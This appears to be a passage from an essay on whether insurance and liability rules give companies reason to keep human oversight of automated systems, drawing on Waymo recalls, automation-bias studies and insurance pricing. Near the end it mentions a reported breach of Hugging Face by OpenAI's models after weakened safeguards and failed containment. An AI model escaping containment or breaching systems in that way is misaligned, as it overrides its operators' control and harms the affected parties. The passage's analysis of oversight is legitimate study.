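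*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two more recalls followed, covering all 4,488 cars. One dealt with police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had already finished that update. The other dealt with closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal investigators were also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after a software update meant to prevent it.

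These failures are compatible with the excellent crash record, because a good average is weak evidence of how the cars handle unusual situations. The cars also share software, so one weakness affects the whole fleet. A person in the driver's seat would probably have noticed the cones. Remote staff may not have had the chance, because software that has misread a closure detects no problem to report. Oversight that begins only when the software reports a problem will miss errors of this kind.

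A regulator made the closed-lane failures expensive for Waymo. The company says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a liability insurer probably had nothing to pay, and a premium based on claims would not have changed.

### How well people check AI decisions

Supervising a machine takes a different skill from doing its job, and people are often bad at it. IIHS makes this point about the partly automated cars on sale, whose drivers must stay ready to take over. Supervising the system is monotonous, drivers' attention drifts, and many trust the system too much.

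Professionals who review AI suggestions can be misled by wrong ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

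A warning about AI errors may not be enough. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw only sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnosis, while those who received some flawed advice, which they were free to ignore, scored about 73%.

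Experiments like these contain more planted errors than a good system would make, which probably makes the errors easier to spot than in real work. But the participants didn't risk harming a patient or losing a licence, so they may have checked less carefully than they would at work.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. The systems in those experiments are now old, and as AI improves, ordinary review will presumably do harm in more tasks.

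Human oversight can still work with fewer reviewers if they are assigned where the risk is highest. In a Swedish trial of more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to sort breast scans by risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest scans, and one read the rest instead of the usual two. The programme found slightly more cancers than standard double reading, with 44% less reading. An insurer that offered lower premiums for having more reviewers would have charged this programme more despite its better results.

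Overseers who rarely do the work may also forget how to do it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics and found that doctors detected growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted AI, but in only 22% of those performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes could explain some of the fall, but the result fits Bauer's assumption that disuse weakens the ability to step in.

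The billion-dollar example assumed that oversight cut the yearly chance of disaster from 1.2% to 0.2%, which means the overseers stopped five failures in six. That now looks too optimistic for a person who only approves what a machine proposes. If overseers stopped 40% of failures, oversight would prevent $4.8 million of expected harm a year and cost $2 million. With $500 million of accurately priced cover, it would save the owners a little under $3 million. If overseers stopped 20%, oversight would prevent $2.4 million of harm but save the owners only about $1.4 million, which is less than it costs, so the owners would drop it. If overseers stopped fewer than one failure in six, oversight would cost more than the harm it prevented.

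### Reviewers who take the blame

A reviewer who catches nothing can still protect a company and its automated system by taking the blame when the system fails. Elish (2019) calls a human operator who has little real control but takes the blame a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where official accounts stressed the mistakes of operators who had received confusing information in the control room.

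The first death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car was a similar case. An Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

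*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that rely on people to check software used by governments. Green concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that their presence makes faulty systems look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before using the software.

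Liability could strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep reviewers who cannot prevent mistakes, depending on the rule. An employer normally has to pay for its employees' negligence, so a company cannot escape a claim just by blaming its own reviewer. But under a negligence rule, a reviewer's signature is evidence that the company took care, and a developer can argue that its customer's reviewer should have caught the mistake. Both companies would then have a reason to want a reviewer in place, even an ineffective one. Strict liability removes most of that advantage for the company that has to pay, because it owes damages for the harm however much care it took.

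### When correct pricing removes people

Even perfectly priced insurance would not give Waymo a financial reason to keep safety drivers in its cars. A driver paid $30 an hour, in a car averaging 15 miles an hour, costs $2 million per million miles. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes over that distance. Even if the driver prevented all of them, each crash would have to cost the insurer about $3 million for the savings to cover the wages, and most injury crashes cost far less. The company would therefore dismiss the driver, and these figures would justify the decision.

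An insurer that priced risk accurately would charge a taxi company with ordinary drivers more per mile than it charged Waymo. Such pricing favours whatever reduces claims at the lowest cost, which will sometimes be an engineer with a cut-off switch and sometimes better software with no human supervision. A legislature that wants people in control for some other reason, such as accountability, would have to require it directly.

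The calculation leaves out rare failures that affect the whole fleet. Such failures are a better reason to give a few people the authority to stop every car than to put one person in each.

### Telling real oversight from a name on a rota

Claims records are too sparse to show whether oversight works. If 100 companies without oversight each had a 1.2% yearly chance of disaster, there would be a 30% chance that none of them had one in a given year. If all 100 had effective oversight, the chance would be 82%. An insurer therefore learns very little from a year without disasters about which kind of company it has been covering.

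Even driverless cars, which crash far more often than power networks collapse, are hard to price from experience. Insurers usually estimate a customer's risk by mixing its own record with the average for similar customers:

estimate = *Z* × own record + (1 − *Z*) × average.

The weight *Z* rises towards 1 as the customer's record gets longer. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, over 116 million miles, and found weights between 0.12 and 0.46. At a weight of 0.3, the estimate for a city where the cars crashed half as often as average would be only about 15% below average.

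Jang also points out that each software release changes the risk abruptly, while the population of human drivers changes slowly. Dismissing the overseers would change the risk just as abruptly, so an insurer could learn little about an eleventh year without engineers in the control room from ten good years with them.

Insurers would have to examine how well a firm's human oversight works, and they may do it badly. Trout notes that critics of insurance have documented box-checking exercises that help customers avoid liability. A firm could easily satisfy such an exercise with a list of reviewers' names. Weil is more hopeful and cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers pay to rate vehicles because they bear the cost of crashes. A similar body could plant faults in simulated shifts and publish how many each company's staff caught. It would need data that companies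 now keep private, starting with how many hours their systems run with and without a supervisor.

### Whether the difference in price is large enough

The electricity company would save $5 million a year by dismissing its engineers. If it had $500 million of cover and its insurer could observe everything the company does, the dismissals would raise its premium by $5 million and its owners' expected loss by $2 million. The combined $7 million is more than the saving, so the company would keep the engineers.

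If victims could prove the company's responsibility only 80% of the time, the total would fall to $5.6 million, and the company would still keep the engineers. If responsibility were always provable but the insurer gave the company credit for only 70% of what the engineers achieve, the total would be $5.5 million, again just enough for it to keep them. With both weaknesses, the total would be $4.4 million, too little for the company to keep them.

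The argument's main difficulty is that it needs six things to be true, and the conclusion can fail even if each is mostly true. Higher insurance limits would leave more room for error. At $1 billion of cover, the same two weaknesses would leave $7.2 million, but insurers do not currently sell AI policies of that size.

### Competitors under a different rule

A careful company gains nothing from compulsory insurance if its careless competitor can avoid it. The competitor might operate from another country, fall below a size threshold or qualify as self-insured. In the billion-dollar example, a company without oversight that avoided the rule would spend $3 million a year less than a careful company subject to it, saving $2 million on oversight staff and $1 million on the premium.

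Insurers can create the same gap under a single rule. Trout notes that some have underpriced risk to win customers. If an insurer charged the careless company $2 million instead of $6 million, that company would pay only $1 million more than the careful one, and cutting staff would still save it more than the extra premium.

The rule also has to cover companies that don't use AI. Suppose a law required automated taxi fleets to insure against their full liability but let fleets with human drivers carry only the legal minimum. The fleets with human drivers would have an advantage because they could leave more of their victims uncompensated, even if they crashed more often.

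### Ten years without a disaster

Deterrence and selection can conflict even if the rule is the same for everyone, the insurer can assess each company accurately, and oversight works as well as the billion-dollar example assumed. Suppose 100 companies keep oversight and 100 drop it, and each is worth $100 million.

| After ten years | With oversight | Without oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that have failed | 2 | 11 |
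| Companies still in business | 98 | 89 |
| Saved on oversight by each survivor | Nothing | $20 million |
| Premiums for $500 million of cover, priced on oversight | $10 million | $60 million |

Without insurance, nearly nine in ten careless companies survive the decade and keep the savings. Through failures alone, it would take almost 70 years for careful companies to outnumber careless ones two to one.

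The savings from dropping human oversight may outweigh the losses from added failures. Dropping it saves a company 2% of its value a year and raises its yearly chance of failing by one percentage point. If companies reinvest what they save and grow in proportion, the combined assets of those without oversight grow about 1% a year faster than the combined assets of those with it, even after subtracting the companies that collapse. Owners make the same comparison when they weigh the saving against their own expected loss. So where owners can lose only the company itself, failures cannot eliminate a cut in oversight that is profitable for them.

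Double liability changes what owners expect to lose, but it does little to change which companies grow, because owners pay only after a company has failed. Its effect on staffing therefore depends almost entirely on whether owners take seriously a failure that will probably not happen while they hold the shares. A chief executive who drops oversight and leaves after five years has a 94% chance of doing so before any disaster. Investors could make owners bear the cost sooner by paying less for shares in careless companies, but they would have to know which companies were careless.

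Accurately priced insurance works sooner because the company without oversight pays $5 million more in premiums every year and saves only $2 million on staff, leaving it $3 million a year worse off. If its managers don't respond to the higher cost, competitors can undercut them. Yearly bond fees had a similar effect on risky oil producers in Texas.

Insurance can also weaken selection against careless companies by keeping them alive after a disaster, as $1 billion of cover would for the company in the example. This would hardly matter if the premium reflected oversight, because carelessness would cost $10 million a year and the insurer could refuse to renew. But if the premium ignored oversight, the careless company would save $2 million a year and no longer face ruin, so selection would favour it more strongly than if nobody had insurance.

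### Losses too large to insure

Everything so far concerns harm that somebody could pay for. Weil calls the largest AI catastrophes "practically noncompensable". They might exceed what any insurer could pay, bankrupt every defendant, or leave no working courts to hear the claims. Government help would somewhat extend the range of harm that could be compensated. The American scheme that shares the cost of terrorist attacks between insurers and the government caps total payments at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic is estimated to have cost the United States. Congress could raise the cap, but taxpayers would then bear more of the loss and AI companies would have no more reason to prevent it.

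Weil replies that many precautions against ordinary losses also guard against extreme ones. His example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment caused a loss small enough for insurers to cover. He expects the worst disasters to begin with the same failures.

Human oversight can reduce both ordinary claims and the risk of catastrophe, but an insurer has reason to pay only for the part that reduces its own claims. Suppose a monitoring team costs $10 million a year, prevents $4 million of insurable losses and also removes a one in 100,000 yearly chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe. The team is worth $164 million a year to society but only $4 million to the insurer, so the insurer would not require it. Some precautions might reduce ordinary claims without reducing the larger danger. For example, software that corrects small errors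 automatically would cut claims, but it would also give operators less practice and fewer warnings before a large error.

### Losses that nobody can claim for

The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not lead to any insurance claims, so an insurer would be right to charge no premium for it.

Compulsory insurance might speed up the replacement of people by automation. The lowest premiums would go to the companies whose automation works best, which are also the ones most able to do without people. Each dismissal could be safe and profitable, with its risk correctly priced. Double liability and bonds against accidents would not slow the replacement, because nothing would have failed.

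Precautions against accidents would also help a little to preserve human oversight. A network operator that keeps engineers because they prevent blackouts also keeps people who know how to run the network without the software. But the operator would keep those engineers only while they saved it more in claims than it paid them in wages.
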